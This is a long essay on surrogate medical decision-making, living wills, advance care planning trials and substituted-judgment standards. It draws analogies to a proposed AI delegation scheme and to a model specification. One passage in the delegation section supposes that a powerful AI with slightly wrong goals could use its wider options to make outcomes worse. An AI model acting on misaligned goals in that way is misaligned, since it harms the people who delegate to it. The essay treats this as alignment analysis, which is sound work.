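For the first kind of patient, who is waiting for better information, the usual two-thirds accuracy figure is less relevant than it seems. This patient needs a daughter who understands the reasons for the earlier answer and will depart from it if the facts turn out differently. Suppose a father refuses a ventilator in an interview because he pictures months on it, and his daughter later accepts one because the doctors expect him to need it for three days. Her choice would count as an error in the experiment, although she may have done exactly what he hoped.

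### Patients who want accuracy and surrogates who want the last word

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a survey in which most patients chose a decision-making method that predicted their treatment wishes more accurately over one that put less stress on their family. At first this seems to contradict Puchalski and colleagues, who found that most patients didn't want anyone to follow their stated wishes.

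The results can be consistent if patients care about getting the right treatment but don't think their earlier answer is the best guide to it. They would then let family and doctor depart from that answer, but still object to a worse guess that made the family feel better. The Canadian residents fit this pattern, since few of them would give up their wishes just to bring their relatives peace. The groups differ too much for the comparison to be strong evidence, but it suggests that many patients who defer want someone who can better judge which treatment is right.

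Surrogates tend to see this differently. In the same paper, 24 of the 26 experienced surrogates thought the surrogate should decide whether to use software that estimates what the patient wants. They reasoned that people responsible for a decision should also have the authority to choose how to make it. One woman, who was making decisions for her critically ill brother, said that whatever the software suggested, "it's still the loved one's decision".

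A surrogate can want control over software without wanting to overrule the patient. Some surrogates worried that hospitals would use the software's predictions to deny expensive care, and keeping the final decision would protect the patient against that. But the five who went by the patient's best interests did disagree with the patient.

One of the older people interviewed by Batteux and colleagues saw a surrogate instead as "sort of their representative in the thinking world". The couples in that study were imagining an emergency, whereas the 26 surrogates had recently made such decisions. Experience may make people less willing to see themselves as messengers. But the interviewers asked the two groups different questions, and both groups were small.

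A larger survey, *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, suggests that patients' values can be overlooked in decisions about life-sustaining treatment. In it, 72% of surrogates named the patient's age as a factor in these decisions, but only 27% named the patient's values, compared with 84% of physicians. Yet 95% of the physicians directed consent discussions to the surrogate, although they thought that 44% of the patients still had full or partial capacity. A surrogate can therefore make the decision even when the patient could still take part in it.

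People who have the final say may still want to share the decision. *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* reports on 60 people in Japan who had made decisions for a relative. The largest group, 43%, preferred to decide equally with the physician. Only one person wanted to decide alone using their own knowledge.

The researchers who interviewed the 26 surrogates suggest that patients should discuss how their surrogates should decide, as well as which treatments they want. A father could tell his daughter whether to follow his words, guess what he would say now, or do what she thinks best. If she isn't willing to decide that way, he can consider choosing someone else. This seems more promising than looking for a general rule about what patients want, since every survey found a sizable group on each side.

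### Appointing someone without understanding the decision

Choosing someone to make a decision can be easier than making it yourself. In a 2011 study, Scott Kim and colleagues tested this with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. They described two hypothetical trials, one of a drug and a riskier one involving brain surgery. Psychiatrists then judged whether each person could consent to the trials, and whether they could appoint someone to make research decisions for them.

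Many people who lacked the capacity to consent to a trial could still appoint a proxy. This was true of about 38% of them for the drug trial and 55% for the surgical trial. The difference makes sense because the surgical trial was harder to weigh, so even people with milder impairment could lack the capacity to consent to it.

A person who consents to brain surgery in a trial has to understand the risks and possible benefit, and that researchers will assign treatments by chance. Appointing a proxy requires her to understand that someone else will decide for her, and to say whom she wants and why.

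The delegation scheme similarly depends on the difference between choosing tomorrow's self and judging the far future. Kim's results are some evidence that people can sensibly choose who should decide a question they can't answer themselves.

They are weaker evidence that people choose well. The psychiatrists assessed whether someone understood what it meant to appoint a proxy, not whether the proxy would make good decisions. A person can be competent to appoint her son and still misjudge how well he would decide for her. A patient with Alzheimer's disease has usually known the candidates for decades, while Ruth may have to choose between versions of herself in circumstances she has never experienced.

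### When it pays to delegate

If the reason for deferring is that the other person will decide better, it should be possible to say how much better they have to be. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides a model for this. The paper is about AI systems, but the model applies to any delegate. It compares deciding for oneself with handing over to an agent who may know more (accuracy), want something different (alignment) and have different options (reach).

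One of their examples involves Alice, who can open a box or leave it shut. The box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and leaving it shut gives her 0. If she opens it, she can expect

(−5 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 2

so she always opens it.

Bob looks into another box and learns one amount that is not in Alice's. If he shares her goals, he leaves her box closed when he sees the 8, because the remaining amounts, −5 and 3, average −1. Otherwise he opens it. This raises her average result to 2.33.

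Now suppose Bob also has a private stake in opening the box, equally likely to be a gain of 4 or a loss of 3. With the gain, he always opens the box regardless of his information, and Alice gets 2.00. With the loss, he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, and she gets 1.83. Her average across the two cases is 1.92.

| Who decides | Alice's average result |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, with better information and no private stake | 2.33 |
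| Bob, with better information and a private stake | 1.92 |

Bob's information isn't quite enough to make up for his private stake, so Alice should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalizes missed gains, which makes the gap wider but leads to the same conclusion.)

If Alice doesn't know whether Bob has a private stake, she can weigh the two cases. Let p be the chance that he has none. Delegating is better when

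2.33p + 1.92(1 − p) > 2

which is true when p is above about 20%. She can therefore be fairly confident that Bob's goals differ from hers and still do better by letting him decide. The exact threshold comes from the invented numbers, but it shows why a patient might reasonably trust a daughter whose values aren't quite the same, provided she will have much better information at the bedside.

The options open to Bob can matter as much as what he knows. In another example, he knows no more than Alice and wants the same things, but can open two good boxes that she can't. If each of them faces one of their available boxes at random, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.90, so she could pay him a fee of 1 and still come out ahead. A surrogate also has options that a patient writing instructions at home doesn't, such as agreeing to a week of treatment, seeing how it goes, and then stopping it.

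An agent with more options also has more ways to make things worse, which is a serious concern if the agent is a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals.

The conditions become much stricter if Alice wants to be sure that delegating is at least as good as deciding for herself in every possible choice. Even if Bob shares her goals, she then has to trust his beliefs completely. Whenever she learns that he expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t too:

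E(X, given that Bob expects at least t) ≥ t

This has to hold for every quantity and every threshold. If Bob's goals may differ from Alice's, she must come to agree with his preferences between actions once she learns what he believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this requirement holds when the range of possible choices is rich enough. If Alice delegates only a narrow range of choices, she can tolerate more disagreement.

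Medical surrogates make a fairly narrow range of decisions, so the daughter can be a good surrogate even if her father thinks her politics are foolish. The final delegate in the AI scheme judges everything M might do, so disagreements that would never matter in a hospital could matter a great deal.

This doesn't mean Ruth must meet the strictest condition. She could accept a delegate who is worse than she is at some choices if she expects better results overall. But she has to estimate those results across a far wider range of choices than any patient considers, including some whose consequences she can't understand.

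The model also leaves out some of the reasons patients give for deferring. In the model, Alice cares only about what she gets from the box, not about who opens it. Suppose she loves Bob, and knowing that he had his say is worth 0.10 to her. Letting the Bob with a private stake decide is now worth 2.02 to her, more than the 2.00 she gets by deciding herself. She is right to let him decide even though he makes worse choices about the box than she does, so it would be wrong to infer from her decision that he is the better judge.

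### A choice made out of love or fatigue

A hospital can usually ignore why a patient chose a particular surrogate. One appointed out of love has the same legal authority as one appointed for good judgment. Doctors need someone to decide, and the appointment settles who that is. If a daughter keeps her father on a ventilator, her father's doctors don't have to conclude that he valued life on one.

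The appointment has to establish more in the AI scheme, because M uses the final delegate's verdict as the measure of how good each action is. Suppose Ruth chooses her brother because he would be hurt if she didn't, or because she is tired of comparing possible worlds. Her choice shows that she would rather have him decide, but it isn't evidence that his view of a good future is close to hers, or to the view she would reach if she thought for longer.

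A simple calculation shows how much such motives dilute the evidence. Say Ruth has two candidates and one of them is the better judge of what she would value. When she chooses for judgment, she picks the better one 80% of the time. When she chooses out of love or fatigue, she does no better than chance. If 60% of her choices are of the first kind and 40% of the second, the chance that she has picked the better judge is

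0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

An observer who assumed that she always chose for judgment would put it at 80%.

M might be able to find out why Ruth chose as she did by predicting whom she would pick after a good night's sleep, or if her brother would never learn of her choice. The right response depends on her motive. If she was tired, M could wait and ask her again. Love is different, because caring about her brother's feelings isn't a mistake. The care-home residents who put their relatives' peace above their own instructions were also expressing something they valued. M can respect Ruth's love by giving weight to her brother's happiness, without letting him define what is good in every other respect.

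The scheme's usual choice of delegate, one's own later self, avoids some of this. Ruth is unlikely to appoint tomorrow's Ruth to spare her feelings, but she may well do it to put off a hard question. A 73-year-old woman in Wan's study said of her end-of-life care, "I will think about it when the time comes." That was risky, since by then she might not be able to think about it. Ruth's AI is supposed to keep her safe and well, so she can safely wait, as long as one of her later selves eventually considers the question.

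## Written instructions as an alternative to a chosen person

Patients can decide on their end-of-life care in advance by writing a living will, which doctors can later follow instead of relying on a relative's guess.

American legislatures, courts and medical associations spent decades urging people to write living wills. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that the policy had failed. They wanted Congress to repeal the Patient Self-Determination Act, which by one estimate had cost hospitals about $102 million in start-up expenses. They did not object to appointing a surrogate and could imagine recommending a living will to a few patients, such as those with an imminent crisis and strong, specific wishes.

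### What has to go right

For living wills to work as a policy, Fagerlin and Schneider reasoned, people have to write one, know what treatment they would want, and say it clearly. The document then has to reach whoever is making the decisions, and those people have to understand and follow it. Even fairly reliable steps add up to an unreliable process. If each of the five succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed in

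0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59% of cases. Most of the success rates that Fagerlin and Schneider collected are well below 90%.

By one estimate, about 18% of Americans had a living will. In one study, all the dialysis patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. Some people procrastinate, some think living wills are for the old or the sick, and some would rather leave decisions to their families. In another study, 91% of veterans suspected that living wills don't change treatment. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England*, a 2024 survey, found that older people liked the idea of a written plan but mostly weren't inclined to complete one.

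The 18% figure makes this step look worse than it is, because most of those people won't need a living will for years. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (Silveira et al., 2010) studied 3,746 Americans who had died aged 60 or over. About 30% of them had needed a treatment decision made after they lost capacity. Of that group, 68% had an advance directive, though some directives only appointed a surrogate.

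People find it harder to know what they will want. Fagerlin and Schneider describe an experiment in which 201 elderly people considered the same treatment described in different ways. They accepted it 12% of the time when it was described negatively, 18% when the wording came from a directive already in use, and 30% when it was described positively. At least once, 77% of them changed their minds.

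The layout of a form can have a similar effect. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, randomly assigned 179 Chinese patients with advanced cancer to one of four directive forms. Life extension was chosen as the goal of care by 66% of patients when the form had it already ticked, and by 33% when the form had comfort ticked. Ye and colleagues conclude that the patients had no deep-seated preferences, which goes too far, since two-thirds of the patients whose form had comfort ticked didn't keep that choice. But a doctor reading one of these forms couldn't tell whether a ticked box was a firm wish or a default the patient had left unchanged.

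Doctors could help patients with advance directives, but they often don't do it well. When researchers recorded experienced doctors discussing directives with patients, the median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the patient spoke for 1.7 minutes. The doctors mostly described hopeless cases and very hopeful ones, leaving out the more common, uncertain cases in between.

Many patients also don't know what their own document contains. When asked, according to the law professor Schneider, they usually say only, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." Early forms expressed general wishes that were too vague to apply, so reformers wrote detailed questionnaires, which asked about more situations than patients could understand. In the later "values history", patients describe their beliefs and doctors infer what treatment they would want. Fagerlin and Schneider doubt that anyone can draw useful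 conclusions from such general statements. They argue that wills for property work better because most people have few heirs and lawyers have had centuries to settle what the standard phrases mean.

Even a clear document may be missing from the patient's hospital chart. Among 182 hospital patients who had completed living wills, only 26% had charts that accurately recorded the directive, and 16% had charts that contained the form. Fagerlin and Schneider consider this the easiest of the five problems to fix, but think the fix would cost too much.

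Finally, somebody has to interpret the instructions. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, relatives predicted patients' wishes no better after reading a living will. But in another study, emergency doctors who had never met the patient predicted better with one. A written directive may therefore be most useful when nobody present knows the patient.

Doctors can still disagree about what a directive requires. In one study, the doctors considered a directive that covered specific treatments, named a surrogate and followed a discussion with the patient. All of them would withhold CPR, but only 82% would withhold artificial feeding, 80% antibiotics and 70% simple tests. Thirteen percent would even withhold pain medication.

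### "No heroic measures" and a treatable pneumonia

Suppose Margaret, who is 74 and lives happily on her own, wrote "no heroic measures" in a living will ten years ago. She gets pneumonia and arrives at the hospital too confused to make decisions. The doctors think antibiotics and about five days on a ventilator would give her an 80% chance of going home as she was before.

If "heroic" refers to machines, the doctors shouldn't use the ventilator, but if it refers to treatment with little hope of success, they should, because Margaret's chances are good. They might also decide that the living will doesn't apply yet, since living wills typically take effect when a patient is terminally ill. So she could die of pneumonia in one hospital and recover in another, with both sets of doctors believing they had followed her wishes.

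A person who writes instructions may not have had in mind the case that later arises. In *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)*, Heyland recalls a fit older woman who firmly said she would never want to be on machines. He asked whether being on them temporarily would be worth it if she would probably return to her usual health. Her determined look changed to something close to panic.

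A simple calculation shows what information is missing from Margaret's instruction. Suppose treatment will either return her to her old life, with probability p, or leave her severely impaired. Give recovery a value of 1, death a value of 0, and severe impairment a value of −v, where v is how much worse than death she would find it. Treating her is better than letting her die when

p − (1 − p)v > 0

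which means that p has to be greater than v / (1 + v). At p = 80%, the doctors should treat her unless she thinks severe impairment is at least four times as bad as recovery is good. Now suppose her kidneys fail on the tenth day and her chance of recovery drops to 20%. Continuing is right only if v is less than 0.25. "No heroic measures" suggests that v is above zero, but the doctors need to know roughly how far above.

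In practice, they would probably start the ventilator and see how she did. Teno and colleagues, whose work Fagerlin and Schneider summarize, found that doctors withheld or stopped life-sustaining treatment only after trying it, once the patient seemed "absolutely, hopelessly ill" or was actively dying. This approach protects Margaret from dying of a treatable infection. But once everyone agrees that a patient is hopelessly ill, further treatment looks pointless even without a living will, so the document changes little.

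Margaret could have written that she would accept two weeks on a ventilator if she was likely to go home. That would have settled the first decision, but her doctors would still have had to work out what she wanted when her kidneys failed.

### Three studies with different results

Most recent research covers advance care planning, in which people think about their values, discuss future treatment, choose a surrogate and record their wishes. The results of three well-known studies seem to conflict on whether helping people do this works.

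The SUPPORT trial (1995) involved 4,804 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors to continue as usual or to receive help that included forecasts of each patient's chances and a trained nurse who discussed the patient's wishes with the patient, the family and the staff. This help made no difference to how well doctors knew patients' wishes about resuscitation or when they wrote do-not-resuscitate orders. It also did not reduce patients' pain, the days they spent in intensive care before death, or the hospital resources they used.

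An Australian trial had much better results. Detering, Hancock and colleagues, in *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (2010), studied 309 hospital patients in Melbourne aged 80 or more. Half received the usual care. The other half were also offered planning with a trained nurse or other health worker, which took a median of an hour over one to three meetings. Staff then filed the documents in the medical record. Among patients who died within six months, doctors had known and followed the wishes of 25 out of 29 in the planning group and 8 out of 27 in the usual-care group. Relatives in the planning group also had less stress, anxiety and depression after the death.

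Silveira and colleagues' evidence comes from interviews in which a relative, usually a child or spouse, described the patient's last days, not from a trial. When living wills gave a preference, 83% of patients who had asked for limited care received it, as did 97% of those who had asked for comfort care. I.M. Matters (2010) reports that only five of the ten patients who had asked for all possible care got it.

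| Study | Comparison | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | Doctors who got help and doctors who didn't | Features of care, such as days in intensive care | No improvement |
| Detering and colleagues | Patients offered planning and patients given usual care | Whether doctors knew and followed the patient's wishes | 86% and 30% |
| Silveira and colleagues | Written preferences and the care patients received | Whether the two matched | Matched for most patients |

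Care can match patients' wishes more closely without changing the total amount of treatment. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 50 want a long stay on a ventilator if they need one and 50 don't. If doctors choose 50 at random for long stays, they follow the wishes of about half the patients. If they give long stays only to the patients who want them, they follow everyone's wishes. The total time on ventilators is the same in both cases, so a trial that measured only ventilator days would show no effect.

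That can't fully explain the SUPPORT result, because real patients' wishes aren't balanced like that. Hundreds of the people in Silveira's study had asked for less than full treatment, and only ten had asked for everything. If better planning led doctors to follow such wishes more often, care should have become less intensive overall. SUPPORT also measured directly whether doctors knew their patients' wishes about resuscitation, and found no improvement.

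The Australian result depends heavily on the word "known". Across both groups, doctors knew the wishes of 36 of the patients who died and followed them in 33 cases. So doctors didn't know the wishes of at least 16 of the 27 usual-care patients who died. A patient who happened to receive the care he wanted would still count as a failure if his doctors hadn't known his wishes. The trial shows that an hour's conversation and careful filing can get a patient's wishes to the doctors, but it is weaker evidence that patients would otherwise have received the wrong treatment. It also excluded people who had no family or who lacked capacity. Lack of capacity ruled out 368 of the 871 people screened.

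Silveira's study is better evidence that care matched the documents than that the documents caused the match. Only 7% of patients who hadn't asked for all possible care received it, so a patient who wanted limited treatment might well have received limited treatment without a document. The study also relied on relatives to remember both what the patient had wanted and what the doctors had done. According to HMP Global Learning Network, these relatives had made the decisions themselves in about 80% of the cases where someone other than the patient had to decide.

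### The dispute over advance care planning

Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, reopened the argument that Fagerlin and Schneider had begun. The three palliative care doctors, who specialize in relieving the suffering of seriously ill people, concluded that planning far in advance doesn't improve end-of-life care, and that hospitals and researchers should put their effort elsewhere. Morrison was blunter when he told KFF Health News, "Decades of research demonstrate advance care planning doesn't work."

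Morrison and colleagues base their case partly on two large reviews that found no link between planning and care that fits patients' goals. They also cite five later trials with 15,152 participants in total, most of them nursing home residents. They report that none of the trials found a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, use of health care, or chance of receiving care that fitted their goals.

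This is stronger evidence than SUPPORT's because it covers whether care matched patients' goals. But the trials tested very different things. The largest tested planning videos in nursing homes. Another, with 515 patients, tested preselected options on directive forms, so it can't show whether having a directive is better than having none.

Morrison and colleagues think the problem is asking people about imaginary situations. They list eight steps that have to succeed, including some that Fagerlin and Schneider leave out, such as surrogates using substituted judgment and hospitals having the resources to provide the care. They also worry that written plans can do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some overwhelmed hospitals made treatment decisions from documents instead of talking to the patient or surrogate. They propose instead that people appoint a trusted surrogate in advance, and that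 researchers improve the conversations surrogates and doctors have when a real decision arises.

Some replies accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning* (2022) argues that planning fails because clinicians don't help record the context behind patients' wishes, and that clinicians should be more involved. Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling wrote another reply. When guests with opposing views later discussed the subject on the GeriPal podcast, the hosts were surprised by some of the points on which the guests agreed.

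*Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* (2024) cites a systematic review that may explain part of the disagreement. It found that planning led to care that fitted patients' goals only in studies of people close to death. That makes sense if the problem is having to imagine a situation, because a dying patient can discuss an illness she already has. The Australian trial fits this pattern fairly well, since its patients were at least 80, in the hospital, and had almost a one in five chance of dying within six months. The few patients to whom Fagerlin and Schneider would still recommend a living will fit it too. The 2024 article proposes renaming the process "advance care preparation" and using it to educate patients, help them share their values and prepare them for later decisions.

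Research published since then hasn't settled the dispute. *Advance Care Planning and Frailty in Nursing Homes* (Sánchez Ortiz, Forcano Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Spanish nursing home where 74 of 79 new residents accepted an offer of advance care planning. The process took an average of 139 minutes. Residents were very satisfied, but the study didn't test whether they later received the care they had chosen. Their ratings may mostly reflect goodwill toward the staff, since 91% also reported that their mobility had improved, which a conversation about future care is unlikely to achieve.

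In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve an earlier step with AI assistants that ask about a person's values, answer medical questions and go over the consequences of each choice. They first watched consultations in Taiwan and interviewed the staff. A social worker described a patient who said nothing during the consultation and chose every treatment. When the shocked family asked questions afterward, they discovered that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient had to sign a new directive. In a test with 12 people, the assistants improved knowledge and confidence. This may not lead to better directives, since people can be confident about a choice they would reverse after talking to their families.

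After five large trials with disappointing results, a fair reading is that advance care planning can help when death is near and staff make sure the patient's wishes reach the doctors, but that the case for asking every healthy adult to write treatment instructions is weak. *Effectiveness of digital tools in promoting advance care planning*, the protocol for a review planned in January 2026, still describes the benefits of planning as well established, including care that better fits patients' preferences. The trial results make that hard to defend as a general claim.

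### Instructing or appointing

Fagerlin and Schneider recommend appointing a person, as do Morrison and colleagues 17 years later. The main advantage is that a surrogate learns things the patient couldn't have known. Margaret's son could agree to the ventilator after hearing that the doctors expected her to need it for five days, then reconsider when her kidneys failed. Naming him also takes only one fairly familiar decision, instead of the dozens of unfamiliar ones needed to write instructions.

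But a surrogate might keep Margaret alive because he can't bear to lose her, and sincerely believe she would agree. If she named him but left no instructions, the doctors have little basis for challenging him. A written refusal of long-term ventilation gives them something to check his decision against. It also helps in places that require strong evidence of a patient's wishes before anyone stops treatment, as Missouri did in the Cruzan case.

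Even when a patient has appointed someone, another person may end up making the decisions. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study of 39 cases in which the patient lacked capacity and the living will was in the medical record. In 30 of them, the person making decisions wasn't the one the patient had appointed. They use this as evidence against living wills, but it is at least as troubling for their own recommendation. Some people also have nobody to appoint. In the Spanish nursing home, 15% of residents had no social support.

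Many directives combine instructions with an appointment. Of the 70 patients in the Australian trial who completed a formal plan, 30 did both, 26 only appointed a surrogate, and 14 only recorded wishes. Fagerlin and Schneider are skeptical of combined forms because adding instructions brings back all the problems of writing them. *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* reports that some people with dementia prefer to state their wishes aloud rather than in writing, so as not to limit their surrogate's options.

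A combined directive works best if the patient specifies which part takes priority when the two conflict. Margaret might write that her son can overrule everything except her refusal of permanent tube feeding. The doctors would then have one firm rule to follow, and her son could still decide how to treat the pneumonia.

### Written guidance for AI models

AI companies face a similar choice between detailed instructions and judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The revised Spec leaves more to the model in those situations, but treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest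 signal of what people value.

Moving from detailed forms to general values didn't make living wills much easier to apply, which gives some reason for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Doctors left a similar gap when they discussed only hopeless and hopeful cases with patients. OpenAI has one large advantage over Margaret, though, because it can watch how its models apply the Spec and rewrite the parts that go wrong.

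In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, but also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In the delegation scheme, M has to treat its predictions of what H1 and every later delegate would decide as decisions they have made. Ruth would at least have agreed to this beforehand, as a patient does when she lets a surrogate speak for her.

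## Which version of the patient is being represented

Under substituted judgment, the daughter has to work out what her father would choose if he were able to. Sometimes this question may have no definite answer, rather than one that is just hard to find.

English judges first applied the standard to money. In the early nineteenth century they could spend an incapable person's property only for that person's benefit, so they couldn't help a needy relative even if the owner would clearly have wanted to help. They got around this restriction by considering what the owner would have wanted, as Phillips and Wendler (2014) recount in *Clarifying substituted judgement*. American judges applied the idea to medical treatment in the 1970s.

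### A question with a piece missing

Taken literally, the question is self-defeating, because if the father were capable of deciding, he presumably wouldn't have had the stroke and wouldn't need a ventilator. The philosopher Edward Wierenga raised an objection of this kind in 1983, and Nagasawa (2008) discussed the same cases.

Few people think this objection is fatal. The daughter can imagine her father waking for ten minutes, clear-headed and aware that he will then slip back into the coma. The judges in the Quinlan case imagined Karen in much the same way. Johansson and Broström (2011) accept in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* that a more careful account of such imagined situations may avoid the objection.

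But someone still has to specify which version of the father wakes up. *What the patient would have decided* (Broström, Johansson and Nielsen, 2007) calls the usual wording of the standard "indeterminate in content" because it leaves open the imagined patient's capability, outlook and circumstances when he decides. Broström's thesis, *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007), describes several ways to fill the gap. The daughter could imagine her father as he was when last capable, as he was when most capable, or as he characteristically was. She could also imagine him deciding under better conditions than he ever had.

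These versions of him may disagree. Frightened in the ambulance, he might have begged for every treatment. At 45, running his own business, he might have accepted a risky treatment for any chance of getting back to work. On an ordinary evening last spring, a few years after his wife's death, he might have said he'd had enough. The gap in the standard does no harm if these versions agree, but families are more likely to need a standard when the versions disagree.

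Broström favors somewhat idealized conditions, in which the patient knows the relevant facts, has thought the matter through and isn't unduly influenced by other people. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a person's volition, and it has a similar drawback. The more the daughter improves her father in her imagination, the less she can rely on what she knows of him and the more she has to fill in herself.

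It is also unclear why a hypothetical choice deserves respect. Doctors respect a capable patient's refusal partly because he is usually the best judge of his own interests, and partly because choosing freely is valuable in itself. A man in a coma is neither judging nor choosing. Broström considers six reasons of this kind and concludes that none, without further argument, supports following hypothetical choices.

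He suggests instead that a surrogate shows respect by trying to see things as the patient would, and that an honest mistake isn't harmful just because it is a mistake. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, similarly wonder whether it is valuable for families and doctors to struggle with the question together, even if they can't answer it accurately. It may be, but that would do little for a patient who spent three months on a machine he would have hated.

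If Broström is right, the accuracy experiments didn't quite test substituted judgment. They asked patients, under ordinary research conditions, what they would want in an imagined illness, whereas the standard, as he interprets it, concerns what they would choose under good conditions in the real one. Surrogates might be better at working that out than at guessing answers to a questionnaire. Johansson and Broström later argued, in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment* (2014), that three objections based on empirical research give no reason to abandon the standard.

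The logic is sound, but it offers families little reassurance, because nobody has shown that surrogates are better at identifying idealized choices than actual ones. A daughter who can't predict her father's answer to a plain question is unlikely to do much better on a question he never considered.

### Rival standards

The main alternatives are easiest to compare using one case. Suppose surgeons could place a breathing tube through the father's neck, which would let his doctors wait another two months to see whether he wakes. The doctors think he has a one in four chance of going home. He was terrified of surgery all his life and twice called off operations he needed. Both times he was ashamed afterward and told his daughter he wished he had been braver. He also said he would put up with a lot to see his grandchildren grow up.

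On the usual reading of substituted judgment, the daughter should refuse the operation, because he would have called it off.

The philosopher Daniel Brudney thinks the point of asking what a patient would choose is to keep the patient's life authentic, or true to the person living it. In his earlier work, as Phillips and Wendler describe it, this means continuing the life the patient actually led, which would also favor refusing. But Brudney thinks authenticity is easier to override than a capable person's actual decision, so the father's interests and his family's could still outweigh it.

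As Moore and colleagues summarize it, Brudney's recent version depends on how long the patient held the relevant values, how well those values fitted together, how far he endorsed them on reflection, and how committed he was to them. Brudney's example compares a lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness with a recent, not very devout convert who has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion, which should nearly settle the matter for the first patient but may count for fairly little for the second. The father's fear lasted for decades, but he never endorsed it, so on this version it shouldn't count for much either.

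Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed "substituted interests" in 2010. In their model, the surrogate and the doctor decide together what would be best for the patient as a unique individual, based on his values. In Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests*, Sulmasy says that doctors are too quick to ask what the patient would have wanted. He says families often don't know this, but do know what kind of person the patient is, which doctors neglect. After hearing about the father's fear and his grandchildren, the doctor would recommend for or against the operation. Sulmasy and Snyder acknowledge that this could bring back medical paternalism.

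Phillips and Wendler want the surrogate to promote the life the patient valued, including the effect he wanted to have on other people. They discuss a woman who always refused injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics. If she refused on religious grounds, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. If she refused out of a fear that she thought baseless and regretted, her past refusals are no reason to withhold the drugs. By the same reasoning, the father should have the operation.

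| Standard | What the daughter tries to do | Result for the father |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment, usual reading | Choose as he would have chosen | Refuse |
| Authenticity (Brudney's recent version) | Keep his life true to itself, while weighing his interests and his family's | Probably accept |
| Substituted interests (Sulmasy and Snyder) | Decide with the doctor what is best for him as an individual | Depends on how hard the two months would be on him |
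| Endorsed life (Phillips and Wendler) | Promote the life he valued | Accept |

The differences may matter less in practice. *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making* (Phillips and Wendler, 2015), a reply to critics, quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who expects most surrogates and clinicians to respond to roughly the same concerns whichever interpretation they use. That seems right for most patients, since people usually choose in line with what they value. But the standards lead to different decisions for someone like the father, who regretted his own choices.

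The endorsed life approach handles his case best, because it doesn't make his daughter repeat a mistake he recognized. But it works only because he told her about his regret. If he hadn't, any relative who wanted a different outcome could argue that "he didn't really mean it." The approach also permits more than one acceptable answer. Phillips and Wendler point out that people's values often don't determine their choices, such as which of five favorite restaurants to go to, so a surrogate needn't always search for the one right decision.

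They also say that when a patient's values have changed, surrogates should go by the values she held when last capable, because acting on the values a 60-year-old held at 30 doesn't respect her. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper, likewise bases substituted judgment on the values a patient held when last autonomous. How much this rule matters depends on how much people's wishes change.

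### How steady treatment preferences are

Two reviews seem to disagree about whether patients' end-of-life preferences are stable. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. Preferences to refuse treatment were generally steadier than preferences to receive it. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies of 5,711 patients and concludes that such preferences are unstable. In 10 of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

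Much of the disagreement could come from counting. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, so researchers who ask more often will find more instability. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a patient's answer differs from the previous one each time. A study that asks twice will find that 15% of patients changed. A study that asks seven times will find that

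1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62

or 62% of them did, although the patients are no less steady. The review shows this pattern. Among its 15 better studies, each additional round of questions went with about seven percentage points more patients changing. The reviewers also used the highest figure whenever a study gave several.

Individual studies that asked people about their preferences only a few times mostly found that those preferences were stable. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Granada kept the same preferences after 18 months. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that 12% of 5,646 older Americans changed their preference about limiting treatment at some point in eight years.

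Some of a patient's wishes are less stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they placed on comfort was stable in 86% of them, but the importance they placed on extending life was stable in only 61%. A decision about a ventilator depends heavily on that second preference.

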